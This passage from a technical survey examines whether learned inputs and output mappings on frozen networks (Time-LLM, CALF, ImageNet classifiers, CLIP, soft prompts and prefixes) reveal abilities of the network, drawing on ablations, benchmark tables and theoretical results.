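Tan and colleagues' counts make the language models look worse than they are. If the full system and its three reduced versions were equally good and ranked by chance, a reduced version would win three-quarters of the time, or in 19 or 20 of 26 comparisons. The result for OneFitsAll matches this exactly. It is fairer to compare the full system only with the version that simply removes the language model, and those two are close. Where a full system did win, its confidence interval often overlapped with that of the version without a language model.

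Equal quality is still striking given the difference in size. On the weather data, Time-LLM had 6.642 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train. Removing Llama left 198,000 parameters and cut training to less than two minutes.

This small number suggests that the removal took out the text prototypes as well. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so mixing them into even 100 prototypes would take 3.2 million parameters. What remained would be little more than rescaling, a linear layer for the patches and a linear layer for the forecast. Apart from the rescaling, such a system computes each forecast as a weighted sum of past readings. Tan and colleagues note that DLinear, an earlier forecaster of this kind, had already beaten the best transformers of its time.

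They also built a small model that cuts the series into patches and applies one attention layer. It performed about as well as the systems with language models, which suggests that the patches are an important source of the accuracy.

### Random weights in place of a trained language model

Tan and colleagues ran the untrained-network control on CALF, using eight datasets and two error measures. They started GPT-2 from either pretrained or random weights, then either trained it or kept it frozen. Across the 16 comparisons, random weights with training gave the best result eight times, frozen pretrained weights five times, pretrained weights with the usual LoRA training three times, and frozen random weights never. Tan and colleagues conclude that pretraining on language is unnecessary for forecasting.

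The comparison with training is slightly uneven, because training could change all of GPT-2 in the random version but changed only the small LoRA additions in the pretrained version.

The relevant comparison for reprogramming is between the two frozen versions of GPT-2. Pretrained weights gave lower errors than random ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, though by no more than about 3%, and random weights did better only on the influenza data. Taken alone, this would be modest evidence that something learned from language carries over to forecasting.

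To three decimal places, the version of CALF with no language model beat frozen, trained GPT-2 in six of the 16 comparisons, lost in six and tied in four. So trained weights did about as well as no language model, and random weights did slightly worse. As with ResNet-50 on DBPedia, the advantage of trained weights over random ones may only be that they obstruct the input less.

Tan and colleagues also shuffled the readings to test whether language models make special use of their order. On the hourly transformer data, complete shuffling raised Time-LLM's error by 52% and its reduced versions' errors by 50 to 56%. They conclude that the full systems were no more sensitive to order than the reduced ones. The influenza data don't fit this conclusion. Shuffling them raised Time-LLM's error by 99% and its reduced versions' errors by 73 to 77%. But this dataset has only 966 time steps, and a system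 that reacts more strongly to shuffling doesn't necessarily forecast better from unshuffled data.

### Objections to the ablations

The most serious objection is that Tan and colleagues' version of Time-LLM often did worse than the published one, although they say they reproduced the original results. On the influenza data, its mean squared error was 2.017, while Jin and colleagues had reported 1.435. On the eight datasets with published scores, the published Time-LLM did better than the best reduced version in each case in nine of 16 comparisons, worse in five and the same in two.

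This doesn't show that Llama contributes, because the published and reduced systems ran under different conditions. Whatever made the original Time-LLM better might also have improved the reduced versions. But the score of 26 out of 26 does depend on the replication.

If Llama had useful knowledge of patterns, it should help most when there are few examples to learn from. With only 10% of the training data, Time-LLM and its version without Llama performed about equally well over seven datasets. Time-LLM did clearly better on the two hourly transformer datasets, with a mean squared error of 0.555 against 0.621 on one of them, and slightly worse on the two that record the same quantities every 15 minutes. Tan and colleagues took the Time-LLM figures for this test from the original paper, so the comparison has the same problem of unequal conditions. They ran CALF themselves, and its version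 without GPT-2 did better in 12 of 14 comparisons.

The August 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed. It warns that removing the language model while also changing the encoder, the rescaling or the effort spent on tuning tests a different system, which leaves the value of pretraining unknown. The warning applies even to simply removing Llama from Time-LLM, if that also removed the prototypes.

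The comparison needed depends on the claim. Measuring what Llama's pretraining adds to Time-LLM would require replacing only Llama's weights and keeping the prototypes, prompt and tuning the same. The experiment with random weights came closest to this, but it used CALF rather than Time-LLM. However, a far smaller system without Llama forecasts about as well, which is enough to refute the claim that good forecasts demonstrate a latent ability in Llama. We would expect Time-LLM to be this accurate whether or not Llama has the ability.

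Tan and colleagues still see promise in language models for time series, more so in tasks that combine numbers with text, such as reasoning about why a series changed. A more direct test of latent ability would be to remove the trained parts, write the past readings as ordinary digits and have the model continue the text. Any success would then have to come from the model. Jin and colleagues decided against writing the readings as digits because language models handle long decimal numbers poorly and split them into tokens inconsistently, which are sensible reasons if the aim is accurate forecasts.

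### When the transformation is the model

A trained input transformation can itself be the model that solves the task. On most of the text datasets, the learned patches and a linear layer matched or beat a reprogrammed ImageNet classifier, and forecasting took little more than linear layers on patches of the series. In both cases the system with the frozen network succeeded, but its success is almost no evidence about the network. Even a small transformation can be enough, as it was for Time-LLM, where the 0.198 million parameters left over were about 0.003% of the original number.

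Whether the learned part responds to the individual input matters more than its size. If it does, the experimenter can train it without the frozen network, using a simple output layer, and measure how well it performs. Output layers need the same scrutiny, since Time-LLM and CALF also train theirs.

A soft prompt is different because it is the same for every example. Without the language model, the prompt alone would give the same answer to every question. Any step that distinguishes between questions must therefore happen inside the frozen model, so a soft prompt can't solve a task the way a table of patches can. It can still supply information about the task, as a program does when it selects useful neurons from a random network.

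## Image classifiers with a learned output mapping

A program that works with a fixed output mapping, like the one from 2018, has to make the network respond differently to the target classes and steer each class to a source label that the experimenter picked in advance. Fitting the output mapping to the target data can remove the second requirement. Since 2020, accuracy has risen as researchers have made these mappings more flexible. On most of the standard tasks for an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a good mapping now works without any learned input.

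### Medical images and access by query only

Companies that sell image recognition online return scores for a picture but keep the weights to themselves, so a customer can't backpropagate through the network. Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, showed that queries are enough to train a program. They used the same kind of frame as Elsayed and colleagues and estimated the gradient from pairs of losses. If W holds the numbers that set the frame, L is the loss, and U is a random direction of length 1, then one pair gives the estimate

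g = d × [L(W + βU) − L(W)] / β × U

where d is the number of entries in W and β is a small step, here 0.01. If the loss falls from 2.000 to 1.998 after the step, for example, its slope along U is −0.2, and moving further along U should lower it more. A single direction reveals little about a frame with more than 100,000 numbers, so Tsai and colleagues averaged q such estimates for each update. That takes q + 1 queries per image, one for the current frame and one for each direction.

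They averaged the probabilities of several source labels for each target class, as Yang and colleagues did for voice commands. To pick the labels, they ran the target images through the network before training and counted which labels came up most often for each class. This scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than picking labels at random.

The target tasks came from medicine, where labelled images are scarce. For the autism task, the input image for each of 1,034 people was a 200-by-200 matrix of correlations between the activity of brain regions. The other tasks were to grade diabetic eye disease in 5,400 retinal photographs and to sort about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions into seven types. The table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-50.

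| Task | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned | Program, exact gradients | Program, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism, 2 classes | 51.6 | 52.9 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| Eye disease, 5 classes | 73.4 | 76.6 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 72.1 | 76.9 | 82.1 | 81.7 |

Losing access to the weights lowered accuracy by less than three points on every task. The comparison with fine-tuning is less reliable. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 barely beat guessing on the autism data. But in *Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on data from the same collection and got 70.2%, compared with 63.5% for their learned frame. With the smaller ResNet-18, the learned frame did better, with 76.9% compared with 60.6% for fine-tuning. With so few people in the dataset, the ranking seems to depend heavily on the network and the training settings.

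Tsai and colleagues then reprogrammed commercial services to recognise autism. A Clarifai content filter with only five outputs (gore, drugs, explicit nudity, suggestive nudity and safe) reached 67.3% accuracy with about $23 worth of queries. A traffic-sign recogniser that they had built with a Microsoft service reached 48.2% with q = 1, 62.3% with q = 5 and 67.8% with q = 10. The q = 10 run cost about $20.

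As with the scrambled digits, whatever was specific to the task must have come from the labelled examples, and it was a small amount. Training on the traffic-sign service took 930 × (q + 1) queries, enough for a single pass through the 930 training scans, or 47 updates in batches of 20. With q = 10, each update combined slopes measured along ten random directions, so the labels influenced the final frame through only about 470 slopes. A frame around such a table in a 299 by 299 pixel image has 148,203 adjustable numbers, so the size of a program can greatly overstate how much it learned.

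The test set had only 104 people, so the margin of error is about nine points. Tsai and colleagues' baselines don't include a frozen network with random weights or a simple classifier applied directly to the correlations. Without these, we can't tell how much a traffic-sign recogniser's trained weights contributed to the diagnosis.

### One pass through the service, then a local model

Query-based reprogramming has done badly on newer models. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested it on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten land-use classes, with 16 labelled examples per class. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, got 59.4% right without a learned input. With Tsai and colleagues' method it got 59.1%, at a total cost of $72. With BlackVIP, a later method that generates a different pattern for each image, it got 60.1%, at a cost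 of $101. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o is robust enough to ignore the small random changes that the gradient estimates depend on.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on LLaVA, which also accepts text and images. LLaVA started at 40.1%, and the two query-based methods lowered this to 34.1% and 39.4%. Because LLaVA's weights are public, they could also train a program with exact gradients, and it reached 91.3%. Both query-based methods fell more than 50 points short of that, so the flat result on GPT-4o is weak evidence about what GPT-4o could do with the right input.

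Their own method avoids the problem by moving the work to another model:

1. It queries the service once for each training image and stores the answers.
2. It takes a local image network, freezes it, and trains a linear layer on top to imitate the stored answers.
3. It learns a program for this local model with exact gradients, and never contacts the service again.

With GPT-4o as the service, this reached 87.2% for 30 cents. That figure is the accuracy of a local model, not of GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues measured the service's contribution in a similar experiment with CLIP as the service. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 47.9% alone, and the local model scored 45.6% after imitating it. A program and a linear layer trained on the local model, using the labelled photographs but not the service, reached 80.1%. The full method reached 85.7%, so the service added about six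 points.

### From random pairs to a trained layer

The output mappings in use today differ in how much they take from the target data. For a network with 1,000 source labels, they work as follows:

1. A random mapping gives each target class its own source label by lottery and uses no data.
2. A frequency mapping runs the training images through the network without a program and counts how often each source label comes first for each class. It pairs the label and class with the highest count, crosses both off, and repeats this until every class has a label.
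3. An iterative mapping, which Chen and colleagues introduced, repeats the count after every pass through the data, because the program changes which labels come first.
4. A Bayesian mapping, which Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming*, keeps the whole table of counts and lets every source label contribute to every class.
5. A trained linear layer gives each pair of label and class its own weight and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, together with the program.

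Cai and colleagues noticed that one-to-one pairs waste information. In CIFAR-10, the best source label for automobiles is "moving van", but trucks claim it first. Suppose there are only three source labels, with these made-up counts for 100 trucks and 100 automobiles:

| Source label | Trucks | Automobiles | Weight for truck | Weight for automobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving van | 60 | 45 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
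| tow truck | 35 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| sports car | 5 | 35 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

The frequency mapping pairs "moving van" with trucks and "sports car" with automobiles, and ignores "tow truck". The Bayesian mapping first computes the share of each label's images that belong to each class. For "moving van" and trucks this is 60/105, or 0.57. It then scales the shares so that the weights for each class add up to 1, which gives the last two columns. (The full method also adds a small constant to the counts to avoid dividing by zero.)

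Suppose the network gives a new picture the scores 2 for "moving van", 4 for "tow truck" and 2.2 for "sports car". The frequency mapping compares 2 with 2.2 and outputs "automobile". The Bayesian mapping adds up all the weighted scores, gets 2.97 for truck and 2.54 for automobile, and outputs "truck". An extended version also counts labels that came second or third, in proportion to their probability.

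These mappings differ in how much they can store. With ten target classes there are about 10³⁰ one-to-one mappings, so choosing one takes about 100 bits. A trained linear layer has 10,010 numbers, including one constant per class, which take about 320,000 bits to store. The Bayesian table has 10,000 entries, but the method computes them from counts and can't set them freely.

Cai and colleagues compared the mappings on 12 tasks, using a frozen ResNet-18 and training a new frame in each case. The table gives the accuracies in per cent for three of the tasks and the average over all 12. Pets contains photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds.

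| Output mapping | Pets | Flowers102 | SVHN | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.3 | 11.0 | 73.5 | 27.2 |
| Frequency | 62.9 | 20.0 | 73.1 | 37.2 |
| Iterative | 65.4 | 27.9 | 75.2 | 40.6 |
| Bayesian | 69.8 | 44.4 | 74.5 | 45.3 |
| Bayesian, extended | 70.6 | 50.1 | 74.2 | 46.7 |
| Trained linear layer | 73.0 | 76.7 | 82.1 | 56.3 |

On Pets, pairing labels by counting instead of at random raised accuracy by 54 points. Specifying a one-to-one mapping for 37 breeds takes only about 370 bits, far too few to describe what the breeds look like. ImageNet has labels for many of the same breeds, so the trained network could already distinguish them, and the experimenter only had to find out which output matched which breed. This is among the clearest cases of elicitation in these experiments, and most of it came from the output mapping.

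On Flowers102, the trained layer reached 76.7% accuracy, while one-to-one mappings reached at most 27.9%. A one-to-one mapping for 102 flowers takes about 1,000 bits to specify, whereas the trained layer has 102,102 parameters. ImageNet has very few flower labels, so a class has to be recognised from a combination of scores for other things. Chen and colleagues found that their iterative mapping paired flowers with source labels that look similar, such as marigolds with "orange" and spear thistles with "cardoon", a plant with similar flower heads. A weighted sum of all 1,000 scores carries far more information about a flower than the score for one similar-looking label.

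On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, all the mappings simpler than a trained layer gave nearly the same accuracy. Labels assigned at random worked almost as well as labels assigned by counting, so most of the accuracy must have come from the program.

### All 1,000 scores, without a learned input

A trained layer and a program normally learn together, so the averages don't reveal what the layer could do alone. Li and colleagues, in their preprint from September 2026, got 88% of the flowers right without a program. They fitted the mapping with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936, which computes a score for each target class c:

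score(c) = z · Σ⁻¹μ_c − ½ μ_c · Σ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

Here z is the list of 1,000 source scores for a picture, μ_c is the average of z for class c, and π_c is the share of training images in that class. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the source scores vary together among images of the same class. The formula gives the most probable class if the scores in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same Σ.

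A small example shows what the covariance adds. Suppose two source scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both rise in bright pictures. The first score averages 1 for class A and 0 for class B, while the second averages 0 for both. A method that compares only averages would ignore the second score. Discriminant analysis weights the scores by Σ⁻¹(μ_A − μ_B) = (2.78, −2.22), so it subtracts most of the second score from the first, which removes much of the variation they share. If the classes are equally common, this lowers the error rate from 31% with the first score alone to 20%.

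The method needs only one pass through the training images, during which it keeps a count of images and a sum of their scores for each class, plus a running total of the products of all pairs of scores. These totals determine the averages and covariances exactly, and solving linear equations then gives the mapping. With 1,000 scores there are about 500,000 different covariances, many of them hard to estimate. Li and colleagues therefore blend the covariance matrix Σ with a simpler one in which the covariances between different scores are zero, and use held-out images to choose among six blending strengths.

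On the same 12 tasks with ResNet-18, this reached an average of 68.6%, compared with 56.3% for a trained linear layer plus a learned frame. But Li and colleagues took the older results from Cai and colleagues, who had left small pictures at their original size in the middle of the frame. A CIFAR-10 photograph then covers only 2% of the input. Li and colleagues enlarged every picture to 192 by 192 pixels, which leaves a border of just 16 pixels. They also report results for matching layouts, again as averages in per cent:

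| Layout of the input | Bayesian, extended, plus program | Trained layer plus program | One pass, no program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, original picture size | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Frame, enlarged pictures | not reported | not reported | 68.6 |
| Program laid over a full-size picture | 50.7 | 60.8 | 69.1 |

With the original layout, the one-pass method scores slightly below the trained layer. Enlarging the pictures raises its average by almost 14 points and its CIFAR-10 score by 25. This change involves no learning, but it helped far more than most learned frames do. The pictures' small size may therefore partly explain the mediocre CIFAR-10 scores from 2018.

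In the last row of the table, the layouts match and the one-pass method is still eight points more accurate. The trained linear layer and program together can represent the one-pass solution and many others, since the layer could take the same weights with the program left at zero. Their lower accuracy must therefore come from training with gradient descent, which either found a worse solution or overfit.

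The one-pass result also has a precedent in linear probes, the linear classifiers that researchers have long trained on a network's features to measure what they contain. ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 scores as weighted sums of the 512 units in its last hidden layer, so any linear mapping of the scores is also a linear classifier on those units. Chen and colleagues included a linear probe in their 2022 comparison. Its accuracy averaged 67.9% over the 12 tasks, practically the same as the one-pass method's, while learned frames with an iterative mapping averaged 40.6%. The probe was more accurate than the frames on every task except SVHN and the autism data.

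Li and colleagues also tested whether training a program afterwards would help. Twenty further passes through the data raised the average from 68.6% to 69.3%. In an extended set of 14 tasks, this training took about 21 times as long, and the version without a program did better on held-out images in 55% of the runs. So for tasks such as naming flowers or foods, the success of earlier reprogramming methods is poor evidence that the learned input added anything a good output mapping could not have provided more easily.

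### House numbers and traffic signs

SVHN is the exception. The one-pass method reached 72.3% accuracy there, while a trained layer plus a program reached 82.1%, even though the latter used smaller images. With the program laid over full-size images, the gap widened, with the one-pass method at 60.6% and the trained layer plus program at 83.7%.

Li and colleagues isolated the program's contribution by fitting the mapping once, freezing it, and then training only the program. Accuracy on SVHN rose from 60.6% to 83.4%, and the whole gain comes from the program because the mapping did not change. The effect was smaller on traffic signs, where accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.5% with the mapping frozen and to 84.5% when the mapping could change with the program.

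A linear mapping can only recombine the features in the network's last hidden layer. If earlier layers have discarded the difference between a 3 and an 8, which didn't matter for labelling photographs, no mapping can restore it. A program can switch units in those layers on or off, so that differences present in the early layers reach the last one. The tasks with the largest gains also fit this explanation, because ImageNet contains many animals and plants, but labelling its images rarely requires telling digits apart.

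Results from Cai and colleagues support the same conclusion. They computed the Bayesian mapping only once, before the program had changed anything. Compared with updating the mapping throughout, this lowered accuracy by ten points on both SVHN and traffic signs, but by only one or two on satellite photographs and pets. They conclude that the program matters more when the target task is further from the source task. Flowers102 is an exception to this pattern, with a drop of almost 14 points.

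SVHN's distance from the source task makes new learning more likely, so the SVHN result may not be a case of elicitation that only an input can achieve. A program laid over a full-size picture has 150,528 numbers, and SVHN has tens of thousands of labelled images for training them. Englert and Lazić's programs enabled networks with random weights to classify simpler digits with about 90% accuracy, so some of the ability could come from the architecture. Li and colleagues ran no untrained-network control on SVHN. Repeating their frozen-mapping experiment on a ResNet-18 with random weights and corrected scaling would show how much of the 23-point gain depends on ImageNet.

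### CLIP, where class names fix the mapping

CLIP makes the input's contribution easier to measure. It has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors, trained so that matching images and captions have similar vectors. To classify a picture, an experimenter writes a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose sentence has the vector most similar to the picture's. The class names therefore fix the output mapping before the experimenter uses any labelled examples.

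This means the program no longer has to steer classes to arbitrary labels, and the labelled examples can't put information into the mapping. It also provides a baseline, CLIP's accuracy with no learned input, which an ImageNet classifier with arbitrary labels doesn't have. Subtracting this baseline from the accuracy with a program gives the program's contribution. Language models are similar, since they already answer in words.

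Zhang and colleagues report both figures for ten datasets, using 16 labelled images per class and exact gradients. The table is sorted by gain and lists accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | CLIP without a program | CLIP with a program | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 21.0 | 65.1 | 44.1 |
| Satellite photographs | 47.9 | 90.9 | 43.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 17.9 | 60.2 | 42.3 |
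| Textures | 43.9 | 62.0 | 18.1 |
| Flowers | 71.3 | 86.8 | 15.5 |
| Human actions | 66.9 | 74.0 | 7.1 |
| Scenes | 62.6 | 66.7 | 4.1 |
| Pets | 89.1 | 90.7 | 1.6 |
| Cars | 65.2 | 66.2 | 1.0 |
| Food | 85.9 | 81.6 | −4.3 |
| Average | 57.2 | 74.4 | 17.2 |

Learned inputs produced gains of more than 40 points on three tasks, including the two where programs also helped ResNet-18 most. The program added little on tasks where CLIP already did well, and it made performance on the food task worse.

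Elicitation is more plausible here than in the ResNet-18 experiments because there is so little training data. The satellite task has ten classes and 160 training photographs, so the labels contain at most 531 bits. It is hard to see how training on so few labels could have produced a program, the same for every picture, that built a land-use classifier with 91% accuracy out of features unrelated to land use. CLIP's weights must have contained most of what the task required. The same argument applies less strongly to house numbers, because accuracy there reached only 60%.

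Part of the gain may come from correcting a bias in the mapping rather than from improving how CLIP processes the pictures. If CLIP tends to match nearly every satellite photograph with the sentence for "forest", a program can raise accuracy just by lowering that score for all pictures. Experimenters could check for this by learning one constant per class, ten numbers in all, and adding them to the scores. Only the gain beyond what these constants achieve would require a change in the features.

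Class names don't completely fix the mapping, because the wording of the sentences around them also matters. Chen and colleagues applied their iterative method to CLIP, choosing among 81 sentence templates while training a program. For buttercups, the method selected "a close-up photo of a buttercup" over the standard sentence. Choosing templates raised accuracy on Flowers102 from 70.0% to 83.7%, although picking one of 81 templates takes only 6.3 bits per class. On house numbers, accuracy rose only 1.3 points, from 89.9% to 91.2%. Their figure for house numbers is much higher than Zhang and colleagues' figure, probably because they trained on more than 16 images per class.

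Work from 2025 changed both the input and output sides. *Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models* describes each class with several sentences about its attributes instead of one standard sentence. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* adds several learned patterns with complementary roles. Li and colleagues list average results for both over 11 datasets and four versions of CLIP, with 16 images per class. An ordinary learned frame reached 66.5%, the method with attributes 70.0%, and the one with several patterns 71.4%. More than half of the 4.9-point improvement came with the richer descriptions, which belong to the output side.

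Li and colleagues also applied their one-pass method to CLIP, using the similarity between an image and 20 descriptions of each class as the source scores. It averaged 77.2% accuracy with no learned input. This gives up the advantage of a fixed mapping, because the method learns from the labels how to weight the descriptions. For Flowers102, it computes 2,040 weights for each of the 102 flowers, more than 200,000 in total, from 1,632 labelled pictures.

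A learned input helps CLIP a lot on satellite photographs, but it doesn't always beat a learned output mapping there. The 2025 method with several patterns beat the one-pass mapping 88.5% to 82.3% with one version of CLIP, but lost 72.2% to 82.9% with another. Both comparisons used the same kind of labelled pictures and the same kind of task, so whether an ability is easier to reach through the input or the output depends partly on the network.

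## What a learned prefix can compute in a transformer

Soft prompts descend directly from the image experiments. Hambardzumyan, Khachatrian and May (2021) called their method WARP, for *Word-level Adversarial ReProgramming*. It learns a program, which is a set of vectors placed among the word vectors at the input of a frozen language model. It also learns an output mapping, which has one vector per class and picks the class whose vector best matches the model's output. Prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues introduced the same year, trains no output mapping.

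Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts did clearly worse than full fine-tuning on small versions of T5, and that the gap shrank as the model grew until the two were level. This trend could reflect elicitation, since larger models have already learned more and the prompt has less to supply. But the prompt may also be a more powerful program in a larger model, because each of its vectors has 4,096 numbers in the largest T5, compared with 512 in the smallest, and can influence more layers.

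Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, learned vectors at every layer and found that learning them only at the first layer worked much worse. They rank full prefixes as the most powerful method, followed by soft prompts and then text prompts. This is because a text prompt is a soft prompt that uses the vectors of real words, and a soft prompt has the same effect as a prefix whose deeper vectors are the ones the model would have computed. So neither kind of prompt can do anything a prefix can't.

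### One attention layer with a prefix

A transformer moves information between positions in a text only in its attention layers. For each position, an attention layer computes a score for every token, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total to get weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of vectors called values, which frozen weights compute from the tokens. For a text of two tokens with exponentials E₁ and E₂ and values v₁ and v₂, the output is

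t = (E₁v₁ + E₂v₂) / (E₁ + E₂)

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out how a prefix changes this. A prefix of one vector adds an exponential E₀ and a value v₀. Let α be the share of attention that goes to the prefix, E₀ / (E₀ + E₁ + E₂). Then

new output = (1 − α)t + αv₀

The prefix shrinks the weights of both real tokens by the same factor, 1 − α, so no choice of prefix can change their ratio of E₁ to E₂.

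Take the text "not good" and suppose that each position can attend to both words. The value of "not" is (4, 0), the value of "good" is (0, 4), and the value of the prefix is (0, 10). The exponentials in the second column are made up.

| Position | Exponentials for "not", "good", prefix | Weights without prefix | Weights with prefix | Output without prefix | Output with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
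| "not" | 3, 1, 4 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.375, 0.125, 0.5 | (3, 1) | (1.5, 5.5) |
| "good" | 1, 1, 6 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125, 0.125, 0.75 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 8) |

At the first position, "not" gets three times as much weight as "good" with or without the prefix. The prefix moves both outputs towards (0, 10), one by half the distance and the other by three-quarters. Because the distance depends on the token, the prefix has a little more freedom than a program in a linear model, which shifts every output by the same amount.

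With a longer prefix, v₀ becomes a weighted average of several values, and the weights can differ from token to token. Trained prefixes seem to make little use of this. Petrov and colleagues found that the split of attention among the prefix vectors hardly changed from one input to another. They suspect that attracting attention conflicts with setting the direction in which the prefix shifts the attention output, and each vector has to do both.

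Most attention layers run several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and add up the results. The limit applies to each head separately, and each has its own α. A prefix can therefore override one head's output and leave another's almost unchanged, much as Englert and Lazić's programs switch off some neurons in a random network and keep others.

### Sorting digits with one layer

To test the limit, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order. It sorted them without a mistake in 91% of cases. Full fine-tuning taught the model to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix on the frozen model got 0%. The trained head attends to the smallest digits first, and a prefix can't redirect it to the largest.

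They suggest that when prefix tuning fails at a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. This experiment gives reason for caution about that inference. Reading the ascending answers from right to left gives a correct descending list 91% of the time, with no further training. The model therefore has nearly everything the task requires, and the prefix fails because the task fixes the order in which the answer must appear. Englert and Lazić's reversed labels caused the same kind of failure.

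A second model had one layer and four heads. It was trained on an equal mix of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2 to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so without a prefix the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a separate one-vector prefix for each task, accuracy was 95% for ascending sort, 90% for descending sort, 95% for adding 1 and 98% for adding 2.

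This is almost pure elicitation, because the weights contain all four skills and the prefix needs only two bits of information to select one. The heads had specialised, so that one attended first to small digits, one attended first to large digits, and two went through the digits in order. Petrov and colleagues also looked at the layer's output at the last input position, where the model settles on a task. These outputs fell into a separate cluster for each task when there was a prefix, but the upcoming task couldn't be identified from them without one.

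A prefix of the same size could not make the first model sort in descending order, but easily made the second do so. This suggests that the ability came from training, although the second model also had three more heads. Testing a four-head model trained only on ascending order would separate the two explanations.

### What changes in the next layer

The limit holds for a layer whose input the prefix hasn't yet altered. In deeper models, one layer's altered outputs are the input to the next, where the relative attention between real tokens can change.

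The "not good" example shows this. Suppose the next layer scores two positions by taking the dot product of their vectors and dividing by 10. Without the prefix, the position of "good" gives both words a score of 0.8, so it divides its attention equally between them. With the prefix, the scores are 4.475 for "not" and 6.425 for "good", so "good" receives 88% of the attention on the real tokens and "not" receives 12%.

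In general, if two positions have the outputs tᵢ and tⱼ in the first layer, their score in the second layer is proportional to

(1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢ · tⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)αⱼ tᵢ · v₀ + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) v₀ · tⱼ + αᵢαⱼ v₀ · v₀

The full version also has a frozen matrix inside each product. Only the first term multiplies the two tokens' own outputs together, and the prefix can only rescale it. The other terms let the prefix make particular tokens more or less prominent. Fine-tuning can also change the frozen matrix, which changes which pairs of tokens match. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefixes remain the weaker method in deeper models, but their calculation leaves out the nonlinear layers in between, which make a prefix's effects more complex.

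They then trained a deeper model on the same four tasks and tested it on two new ones. (The paper gives the model's depth as 40 layers in one place and 4 in another.) The first task was to sort the digits in ascending order and add 1 to each, so that 3, 0, 2 becomes 1, 3, 4. The second, called double histogram, was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. The model scored 0% on both tasks before prefix tuning. A prefix of 12 vectors raised its score to 93% on the first and 1% on the second.

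Although the combination is new, nearly all of the ability behind the rise from 0 to 93% comes from the weights. Training had already covered both halves of the task. If the model can apply one known operation after another, the prefix only has to specify which two and in what order. Four operations allow 16 such choices, so four bits would be enough.

LoRA reached 92% on double histogram with exactly as many trained values as the prefix, which got 0% in this comparison, so the prefix's size doesn't explain its failure. The theorem doesn't fully explain it either, because a prefix can influence attention in a model with several layers. A suitable prefix may exist that training didn't find. The first version of the paper, from October 2023, states that prefixes "cannot learn" tasks that need new attention patterns, while the April 2024 version says only that they "may not be able to".

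### Weights that make prompts universal

Other proofs seem to support the opposite conclusion. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct a transformer in which one learned vector can set the response to every possible input token. With three tokens and desired responses 1 → 3, 2 → 1 and 3 → 2, the vector is (3/3, 1/3, 2/3), which is the table of responses divided by 3. The frozen weights look up the entry for each input token. The three real tokens, used in the same position, could select only three of the 27 possible tables.

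Ordinary models also respond to soft prompts in ways they don't respond to single tokens. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different continuations. When they used a single vector as the prompt instead and varied it, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations without searching exhaustively.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, prove a more general result about functions that turn one sequence of vectors into another and whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For any permitted error, there is a single transformer that can approximate every such function, given the right soft prompt for each.

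The construction rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It assigns each function a number, encodes that number in the prompt, and builds a transformer that computes the corresponding function. If the input and output are each a single number between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1, there are ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs for each, which gives 10¹⁰ functions. Specifying one takes ten digits, as many as listing its outputs for all ten inputs. For sequences of three numbers, there are 1,000 possible inputs with three output numbers each, so the prompt needs 3,000 digits.

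So in both constructions the prompt supplies all the information about the task, and the frozen weights supply a general procedure for following it.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator*, also construct transformer weights with which the right prefix can make the model approximate any function. They see no conflict with their earlier theorem, because the prefix can do this without changing the attention among the real tokens.

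A small example (not their proof) makes this plausible. Let the input be a number x, and let a prefix have two vectors whose attention weights, before normalization, are proportional to e^(5x) and e^(−5x). Suppose both weights are so large that the real tokens get almost no attention. If the values of the two vectors are p and q, the output is close to p when x is well above 0 and close to q when it is well below. At x = 0.5, the weight on p is already 99.3%. With more vectors, each can get most of the attention in its own interval, so the prefix can approximate a whole curve. The frozen weights only sort x into intervals, and the prefix supplies all the output values. This works only if the frozen weights allow a prefix vector's interval and value to be set independently, which the weights of an arbitrary trained model may not allow.

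### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on soft prompts. Under fairly mild assumptions about the weights of a one-layer transformer, they construct two training examples that end in the same token but begin with different ones, and show that no soft prompt of any length makes the transformer answer both correctly.

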